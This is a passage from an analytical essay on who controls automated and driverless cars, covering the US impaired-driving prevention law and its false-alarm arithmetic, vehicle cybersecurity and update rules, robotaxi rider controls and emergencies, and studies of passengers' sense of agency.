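The rider has no part in this exchange. If her destination lies inside the closed area, the car has to take her somewhere else. This is easy to defend when the area contains a fire, and a human taxi driver would have to obey a roadblock too. But unlike a line on a company's map, a roadblock is visible to everyone, and someone trying to reach a parent inside the area could at least argue with the police officer there. In a January 2026 draft of the rules, California DMV (2026) had the official give a duration for the closure, which limits the harm if somebody forgets to lift the order.

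### What the "kill switch" law requires

In 2021 Congress ordered a federal standard for technology that keeps impaired people from driving. Critics call Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act the "kill switch" law. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, quotes the definition. The technology must do at least one of these things:

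- monitor how a person drives, identify accurately whether they may be impaired, and "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" if so;
- detect whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre, and prevent or limit operation if it is.

In both cases the system must be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that it works without direct action by the people in the car.

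The definition mentions no remote command and gives the government no power to control cars, although The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, claimed the law would do so. Mondaq's *The Government Mandated “Kill Switch” Coming To A Vehicle Near You* (2026), a legal commentary, explains that the car's own software would make the decision. Even The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), which opposes the mandate, accepts that the law creates no button for the police to shut cars down.

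The law's defenders also overstate their case. Chris Swonger, who heads a trade association for distillers, told reporters that there is "no switch" and "no sharing of data". But a system that prevents a car from moving has the same effect on the driver as a switch that turns it off. And as Mondaq notes, the statute doesn't specify where the data goes or how long anyone may keep it. Thomas Massie, the congressman who tried to remove the law's funding, makes a better objection than DeSantis. He describes a mother whose car classifies her as impaired after she swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet. His example applies to systems that assess driving, but not to those that measure alcohol.

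### How accurate is accurate enough?

NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was at or above the limit, about 30% of all traffic deaths. A technology that prevented even a tenth of them would save more than 1,200 lives a year. The difficulty is that sober trips vastly outnumber drunk ones. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. Suppose a system judges 99.9% of both correctly, and treat each episode as one trip:

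| | Impaired trips | Sober trips |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 million | 226.9 billion |
| Blocked | 126.9 million | 226.9 million |
| Allowed | 0.1 million | 226.6 billion |

The system would stop almost every drunk driver, but

126.9 ÷ (126.9 + 226.9) ≈ 36%

of the trips it blocked would involve one. The other 64% would be mistakes. NHTSA gives a lower figure for a 99.9% accurate system, millions to tens of millions of errors a year, and does not show how it got there. Carmakers warned the agency in 2024 that even one false alarm in 10,000 trips could affect thousands of sober drivers a day. With 227 billion trips a year, it would be about 62,000.

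If the 99.9% system prevented all 12,429 deaths, it would wrongly block about 18,000 trips for each life saved. Some people would accept that to prevent a death, since most blocked trips are only an annoyance, but some of those trips are to a hospital. According to NHTSA, no existing system comes close to 99.9% accuracy.

Detection is hardest near the legal limit, where NHTSA calls the error rate unacceptably high. Congress named the measure after Rana Abbas Taylor's sister, brother-in-law, nephew and two nieces, who were killed in 2019 by a driver with almost four times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. A system that reacted only at twice the limit would have had a wide margin for detecting him, and would probably stop far fewer sober people. The law's alcohol-measuring option doesn't allow this, because it requires detection at the limit itself.

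NHTSA also distinguishes between keeping a parked car from starting, which is probably effective, and stopping a moving car in its lane, which the agency warns could have "significant unintended consequences". It is still studying alternatives for moving cars, including a warning light on the dashboard.

The final rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. It had not formally proposed a rule by 24 October 2026, according to The Blaze. The House voted 268 to 164 in January 2026 to keep the funding, and a bill to repeal the law has not yet had a committee vote. Consumer Reports (2026) says that 2027 model-year cars will not be required to have this technology.

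### Suppliers and intruders

Anyone who gains control of the channel that carries remote commands can use every remote power too. Security researchers have shown that unauthorised access to cars is possible, although a demonstration on one model doesn't show that someone could command a whole fleet.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. Its list of threats includes staff misusing their company's servers, parts compromised before they reach the manufacturer, interference with updates, and manipulation of functions such as a remote immobiliser. Manufacturers have to consider every threat on the list, but a threat's inclusion does not mean that a particular supplier has carried it out.

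An approval authority must refuse a new model unless the manufacturer has assessed the risks of cyberattacks, protected the car against them and tested the protection. The manufacturer has to manage risks from its suppliers, whether foreign or domestic. It must also watch for attacks on cars that customers already own, keep data that lets investigators analyse an attack, and report to the authority at least once a year. These duties last until no car of that model is in operation. The main weakness is that the manufacturer only has to deal with a threat "within a reasonable timeframe", which could mean a day or several months.

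In the United States, *Senator Markey Opens Investigation into Autonomous Vehicle Companies* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) warns that hostile actors could take over a remote-assistance centre abroad and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". This is overstated for companies whose remote staff only advise, because the vehicle's own software would still do the driving even if an intruder at an agent's desk gave it false answers. Someone who controlled the update system could do far more, because an update can change that software. The location of an agent's desk therefore matters less than who can approve an update and whether the car can verify that it is genuine. Regulation 156 requires an update's authenticity to be protected, both before the company sends it and in the vehicle.

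### When a user should be able to refuse

An owner has a good claim to decide about changes that mainly affect her, such as a new menu or the loss of a function she paid for. She has a much weaker claim to keep software that drives past stopped school buses, because the children getting off the bus never agreed to that risk. Manufacturers could separate the two kinds of update. Regulation 156 already requires them to state an update's purpose, which can include whether it is for a recall or for security. They would also have to stop bundling the two kinds together, because an owner who must accept an unwanted change to get a safety fix has no real choice about that change.

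Notifying drivers of remote changes would serve both sides in most cases, because a driver who knows what has changed is also safer for others. Warning a car thief or a drunk driver in advance might defeat the purpose, but when the car won't start, a message can still give the reason and explain how to object.

Logs make it possible to check who gave a command and why. Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer keeps a register of the approved software before and after each update, and an inspector can read the version through a standard port in the car. The authorities can ask for these records. Owners would benefit from similar access because, if their car started braking differently, they could check whether it had recently received new software.

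An appeal has to be fast to be useful to someone standing beside a locked car. For impaired driving, the car could offer a breath test to anyone it has blocked. If that test were also wrong once in 1,000 times, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first system, the 227 million wrongly blocked trips would fall to about 227,000. People who wrongly passed the second test would make roughly 127,000 more drunk trips a year. The two systems' errors would probably not be entirely unrelated, and NHTSA would have to decide whether a breath test fits a law that requires passive technology. In a closed area, firefighters can't wait for a hearing, so a review has to come afterwards, and the closure should end automatically unless an official renews it.

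The strongest safeguard is a ban on immobilising a vehicle in motion. The ban reduces safety only slightly, since a company or the police can still prevent the next start. It needs one exception, for a car that can bring itself to a safe place when its driver has collapsed, and even then the car should pull onto the shoulder if it can reach one.

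## What riders can still control, and how much control they feel they have

A rider in a driverless taxi can control the trip in several ways besides asking for a stop. Most of these are also requests, and the car or the company determines how to carry them out. How much control riders feel they have is a separate question, which researchers have tried to answer in several ways.

### What a rider can do

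Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains the company's passenger safety plan for a California regulator, and Waymo's *In-car features*, a help page, describe these controls:

| What the rider can do | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Change the destination or drop-off point, even after arriving | The car needs a permitted place to stop |
| Tap "Pull ahead" to move a little further | The car proposes the next suitable place, and the rider accepts or cancels |
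| Tap "Pull over" to end the trip early | The software chooses the place |
| Lock the doors, and get out once the car has pulled over | The rider has to check for traffic |
| Call staff through the car, by phone or by chat | An agent typically answers within 60 seconds |
| Sound the horn | Waymo limits how often a rider can do this at pick-up |
| Set the temperature, music, lights, seats and windows | Few limits |

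Riders must not touch any other controls, including the steering wheel and gear shift, even if they have a driving licence. But Waymo's staff can authorise a police officer to switch the car to manual mode and drive it. A person can therefore drive the car, but the company decides who may do so.

Other operators offer physical buttons. Zoox riders can press an emergency call button above their heads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). MOIA, a German ride service owned by Volkswagen, has a support button and a red "SOS/Stop" button above the seats of its test vehicles, which still carry safety drivers. MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* warns that the company may exclude passengers who misuse either button.

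### From the press to the stop

Suppose a rider feels sick and wants to get out. In a Waymo, her request goes through these steps:

1. She taps "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen. On the screen, she may first have to open the cabin preferences.
2. A sound and a message confirm the request and tell her that the car is looking for a safe spot.
3. The software compares possible places. It considers parking laws, free space at the kerb, other road users, the type of road, the rider's convenience and the effect on traffic.
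4. The car drives to the chosen place and stops, unless she cancels.
5. She opens the door. If a cyclist or scooter is approaching, the car warns her by sight and sound, and a symbol on the roof shows people outside that someone is getting out.
6. A support agent may call to check that she is all right.

Waymo gives no typical time for pulling over. If the car is doing 25 mph and the nearest suitable kerb is 300 metres ahead, the rider has to wait at least 27 seconds, and longer if there is a red light on the way. On a freeway at 65 mph, with the next exit 2 km away, the car takes more than a minute just to reach the exit.

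A human taxi driver faces the same traffic and parking laws, but a passenger can tell him that she is about to be sick, and he may decide to stop illegally. She can't give a reason with the "Pull over" button. She could explain the problem to an agent, but if the agent takes 60 seconds to answer, a car doing 25 mph can travel 670 metres in that time.

Waymo weighs the same considerations for an ordinary drop-off as for a stop after something has gone wrong. With a separate button for urgent requests, the car could give less weight to parking rules and congestion. Some riders would press it because they were late, and in a fast lane an abrupt stop could be far more dangerous than feeling sick. But on a quiet street with no free parking space, the button would let a sick rider out sooner at little risk to anyone.

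### When riders cannot stop or leave

In a case widely reported in January 2025, a Waymo taking Mike Johns to an airport in Arizona kept circling a car park. He filmed himself on the phone to a support agent, complaining that he couldn't get out. He had several ways to ask for help, but none gave him direct control of the car. Elliot Slade was in a similar position, at a much higher speed, when his Waymo drove through a freeway construction zone with police behind it.

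People outside the car can also stop a rider from leaving. A driverless car stops for someone who stands in front of it, so a hostile person can hold it in place. Waymo lets riders in danger alert its staff or sound the horn, and the staff can use the outside speakers to warn that the authorities are on their way. The car may also be able to turn round and drive off. However, in a 2024 help page, Waymo told riders who feel threatened to call 911 and warned that the car might stay where it was until the police arrived. Staying in place makes the car easy for officers to find, but a rider whose attacker is beside the window would probably prefer to leave.

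Staff can also end a trip against the riders' wishes. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that Waymo disabled a taxi and alerted the police because two 15-year-olds in it were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from the car. Under its safety plan, Waymo ends a trip and calls 911 when its staff see potentially criminal behaviour. This is easy to defend if passers-by might mistake a toy gun for a real one, but it also means that riders depend on how a stranger interprets what the cameras show.

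If the car can't continue, Waymo's staff can order a replacement or send someone. In 2024, Waymo told riders that its roadside staff would arrive within a few minutes and drive them to their destination. That promise is plausible when one car breaks down, but much less so when hundreds stop at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. Robotaxi companies don't publish statistics on emergencies during rides, so outsiders can't tell how often riders get stuck.

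### When a rider does nothing

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo during a six-minute trip home in Los Angeles and was still in the car nearly an hour after the trip ended. A remote assistant had tried several times to wake him through the speakers and then called 911. He woke up when firefighters opened the door.

Such calls are common enough that emergency workers in Austin call them "sleepers". The city recorded 99 in Waymo's first nine months there, about one every three days. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. If the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital, according to the Los Angeles Times.

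Those three people are why companies can't simply let riders sleep. A human driver can shake a passenger's shoulder and find out within seconds whether he is drunk, asleep or ill, while a remote assistant has only a camera and a loudspeaker. A strongly vibrating seat might wake many sleepers before anyone has to call an ambulance. Roadside staff could also knock on the window first, but if the rider's heart has stopped, even a few minutes' delay could kill him.

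Riders could decide some of this in advance. For example, when booking late at night, they could name a friend for the company to call if they don't respond. This would give a sleeping rider a little influence over what happens to him, though the company would still need to call 911 if he seemed ill. Kasendar didn't object to how Waymo treated him. He said it made him more likely to use the service and felt "safer in a way".

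### How researchers measure a feeling of control

The simplest way to measure people's sense of agency is to ask them. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, a study of household robots, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate six statements from 1 to 5, then averaged each person's ratings into a score. The statements, adapted from an established questionnaire, covered control, intention, free will, decision-making, responsibility and whether people could predict the outcome.

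Questionnaire answers depend on what people understand by "control" and on how well they can judge their own feelings, so psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people cause something deliberately, the action and its effect seem closer together in time than they really are.

Suppose a woman presses a key, hears a tone 250 milliseconds later, and estimates the gap at 180 milliseconds. When a machine pushes her finger down, she estimates the same gap at 240 milliseconds. The 60-millisecond difference measures how much more strongly she connects the tone with her own action. These figures are invented, but experiments follow this pattern.

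Bruno Berberian and colleagues applied the method to automation in a 2012 paper, *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Earlier experiments had mostly used simple key presses, but participants in this study supervised a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. The more the autopilot did, the weaker the binding became, and the binding was related to how much control people said they had. The results suggested that automation can weaken the sense of agency even when a person still gives some of the commands.

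Intentional binding is difficult to use in a robotaxi because the experiments usually involve delays of a second or less, and a car may take half a minute to respond to "Pull over". A rider's estimate of such a long delay would depend heavily on how impatient or frightened she was. Yang and colleagues also point to recent doubts about whether indirect measures predict how well users do with a system.

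Driving studies have therefore often relied on ratings, as the Delft experiment on shared steering did. Research on more highly automated cars often measures trust or comfort instead. These are related to the sense of agency but differ from it, since a passenger can trust a bus driver completely without feeling in control of the bus.

### Who else is in control

Yang and colleagues separated two things that could weaken the sense of agency: the robot acts on its own, or someone other than the user programs or operates it. They asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of the same household robot. Their statistical model gives the following differences on the five-point scale:

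| Robot | Acts on its own? | Third party involved? | Sense of agency, compared with the first robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | No | No | 0 |
| The user teaches it tasks | Yes | No | −0.87 |
| An outside operator steers it | No | Yes | −2.00 |
| The manufacturer programs it | Yes | Yes | −1.88 |

The last figure is the sum of both effects and a correction for when they occur together (−0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 ≈ −1.88). Third-party involvement lowered the sense of agency far more than autonomy did. Users kept much of their feeling of control when the robot worked by itself but in the way they had taught it.

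If the same holds for cars, riders might feel about as powerless in a taxi whose software the company controls as in one with a remote driver. Letting riders set more of the car's behaviour in advance could then help more than putting a human in charge. But this was a small survey about imaginary robots, and 18 of the participants were women and none was older than 34. Riding through traffic is also riskier than using a household robot, and the participants wanted more control over riskier tasks, so riders might want more control than these ratings suggest.

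### Buttons in a car that needs no driver

*Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti's master's thesis from Delft, tested optional controls in a simulated Level 5 car. Thirty-six people wore virtual reality headsets and rode in three versions of the car. One was a baseline, one had buttons labelled "Inform" and "Intervene", and one had the buttons and also explained its driving. Some participants heard the explanations and others read them.

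Most participants found the version with both buttons and explanations the least uncomfortable. Of the 26 who liked the explanations, 22 preferred that version. Spoken explanations led to somewhat higher trust than written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People who liked the buttons trusted the car significantly more than those who didn't. They also intervened less often, though this difference was not significant. Avgousti concludes that even minimal controls can increase trust and reduce unnecessary interventions.

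The evidence for this conclusion is weak, especially for the second part. Liking the buttons can't be randomly assigned, and people who already trusted the car may have been more positive about everything in it. People who were comfortable with automation before the experiment reported more trust and pressed the buttons less, which fits this explanation. The preference for the version with buttons is better evidence, because the same people compared all three versions.

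The thesis also classifies an intervention as unnecessary if the car's own plan was safe and efficient. This definition makes sense for studying whether passengers disrupt a car that drives perfectly. But a rider who stops the car because she has seen a friend on the pavement can then be classified as intervening unnecessarily, even though the car's plan wasn't what she wanted.

### How much people would hand over

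*I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) reports an online survey about control with 206 licensed drivers. Participants imagined sitting in the driver's seat in two situations. In one, another car cut in dangerously on a highway. In the other, their car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street before a school hidden behind trees came into view. Half of the participants saw a simple display, and the others saw detailed information about what the car had detected and planned.

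After each scene, people chose what they would do, from not intervening to taking over. The researchers converted the answers into automation levels from 0 to 3. People who trusted the car more accepted more automation (correlation 0.58), and trust in the first situation correlated equally strongly with trust in the second. But the level of automation people accepted on the highway was unrelated to the level they accepted in the suburb (correlation −0.002).

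This suggests that how much control people want depends on the situation. A correlation close to zero could also mean that the answers were a poor measure of what people wanted. The survey also used still images, and people looking at a picture of a near-collision may not know what they would do in a real one.

A fuller analysis of the same survey, *Information vs situation* (2025), found that the amount of information on the display significantly affected trust and comfort. Tanevska and colleagues also wanted to know how transparency affects the sense of agency, but they asked about confidence, comfort, trust and the preferred level of automation instead. The closest evidence on agency comes from the 14 people who added comments, one of whom trusted the car but "would be happier that I can take over if necessary".

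For Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, 126 licensed drivers chose how much autonomy they wanted for 14 functions in a car. The scale ran from 0 to 4:

- 0: the user acts without help;
- 1: the system makes suggestions;
- 2: the system acts if the user approves;
- 3: the system acts unless the user vetoes it;
- 4: the system acts on its own.

These are some of the average answers:

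| Function | Preferred autonomy |
|---|---|
| Giving a weather update | 2.77 |
| Adjusting the ambient lighting | 2.48 |
| Controlling the navigation | 1.72 |
| Adjusting the temperature | 1.66 |
| Overtaking the vehicle ahead | 1.48 |
| Sending a text message | 1.15 |
| Changing the song | 1.11 |
| Starting to drive | 1.07 |
| Starting a movie | 0.53 |

Danger explains only part of this order. People wanted more control over the choice of song than over overtaking, although overtaking is more dangerous. They tended to give less autonomy to functions they rated as risky for safety, but also to those that could embarrass them or invade their privacy. People may also want to choose a song themselves because they enjoy choosing, whereas few enjoy looking up the weather.

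Robotaxi riders can choose the music, but the car overtakes without their approval. Many of the survey's participants probably imagined themselves at the wheel, since they all had driving licences and received no description of the situation. The survey suggests that many people would expect to approve each overtaking manoeuvre, but this may not apply to passengers. Approving each one would be tedious and often too slow.

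People also differed widely from these averages. Only 20% of the variation came from differences between functions, and another 20% came from some people wanting more autonomy in general. The remaining 60% came from individual preferences about particular functions, along with random noise. For example, one person may want to control the temperature and leave the navigation to the car, while another wants the opposite. Adjustable settings would suit both better than a single default, although occasional riders would have more settings to find.

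### What robotaxi riders report

Deng and He interviewed 18 people who had ridden in driverless taxis in Chinese cities, and heard complaints that the cars were hesitant. The riders' experience ranged from one ride to more than 100. The researchers also took 22 rides themselves.

Riders described a greater sense of agency, including feelings of freedom, ownership and control over the car's operation. Many experienced the car as a semi-private space where they could do personal things without a driver present. They knew cameras were recording them and adjusted their behaviour, but were mostly indifferent to being recorded. A rider can therefore feel freer in a robotaxi than in an ordinary taxi, despite having less influence over where it stops.

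Riders also complained about fixed pick-up and drop-off points and didn't always know what to do in an emergency. Some were anxious about having less control. Others felt safer than with a human driver because the car was cautious and obeyed the law, and because they couldn't get into a conflict with it.

All 18 participants were between 19 and 29 years old, most of them recruited through social media. The sample included no one who had decided never to ride in such a car. Older riders or parents with small children might care less about privacy and more about being able to stop. Time of day may also matter. In an earlier study that Deng and He cite, riders' trust and feeling of safety depended more on control over the ride at night than during the day.

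### Does more control mean more agency?

More control usually gives people more ways to get what they want, but it can also stop them from doing what they want. A Level 2 driver can't rest or read because she has to be ready to take over. One driver Perry and Ammari interviewed found staying ready exhausting. But a driver who stays ready may be able to prevent a crash that a passenger couldn't.

For someone who can't drive, a steering wheel adds nothing. What counts is whether she can order the car, find it, understand what it is doing and get out near her destination. Waymo describes several features that help with this:

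- The app works with screen readers, which read its contents aloud to blind riders.
- The car can chime or sound its horn so that a rider can find it by ear, and the phone can guide her there with vibrations.
- An audio setting explains what the car is doing, such as why it is giving way.
- Support agents can look through the car's cameras and direct a rider who is lost.
- Riders can choose to walk less, even if the car then takes a longer route.

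The last feature is a simpler version of the robot that does what its user has taught it. A rider with painful knees chooses once to ride longer rather than walk further, and the software applies that choice to later trips. She gives no commands during the ride, but the trip fits her needs better.

How much freedom such a rider gains also depends on her alternatives. A blind woman who had to ask her brother for a lift gains a lot, because she no longer has to plan her evening around his. If she could already afford human-driven taxis, she gains less. She may be glad that Waymo always accepts guide dogs, but a human driver could walk her to the door.

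Riders who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle gain much less from the automation. Where Waymo's app offers one, it is a conventional van with a human driver. According to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, teenagers aged 13 to 17 can ride alone with a teen account in the Phoenix and Nashville areas, while in California a minor needs an adult account holder in the car. Waymo's choice of vehicles and its age rules determine who can use the service, regardless of whether the person can drive.

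More control increases a person's agency only if she can use it and it helps her get something she wants. For many riders, a reliable way to stop near a safe kerb would be more useful than a steering wheel. Someone who can drive well might reasonably want both, especially if the car has just taken her through a construction zone.

### Is a reassuring button harmless?

A company could give riders a button that does very little but makes them feel better. The case for it is that fear can ruin a safe trip or lead people to choose a more dangerous form of transport. If a nervous rider relaxes because she can press "Inform", and nothing else changes, the button doesn't seem to harm anyone.

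In an emergency, a button that has no effect on the car may delay a rider who believes it works. Suppose she smells smoke and presses a button that only records her concern. She waits 20 seconds for the car to react, during which it travels about 220 metres at 25 mph. Without that button, she might have pressed "Pull over" at once.

The button could also affect her decision to get into the car, because it can raise her trust without making the car any better. If she would have stayed at home knowing that she couldn't stop the car, she has lost the chance to make that choice.

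A control can take time to work without misleading riders. Waymo's "Pull over" button may take a minute to have its full effect, but the screen shows the rider what the car is trying to do. A button that only calls a member of staff can also be very useful, provided that riders know this is all it does. Labelling a red emergency button "Stop" is riskier, because a frightened passenger will expect the vehicle to stop when she presses it. If the button only connects her to a control centre, a label such as "Call for help" would make it clear that she still has to ask someone to stop the vehicle.
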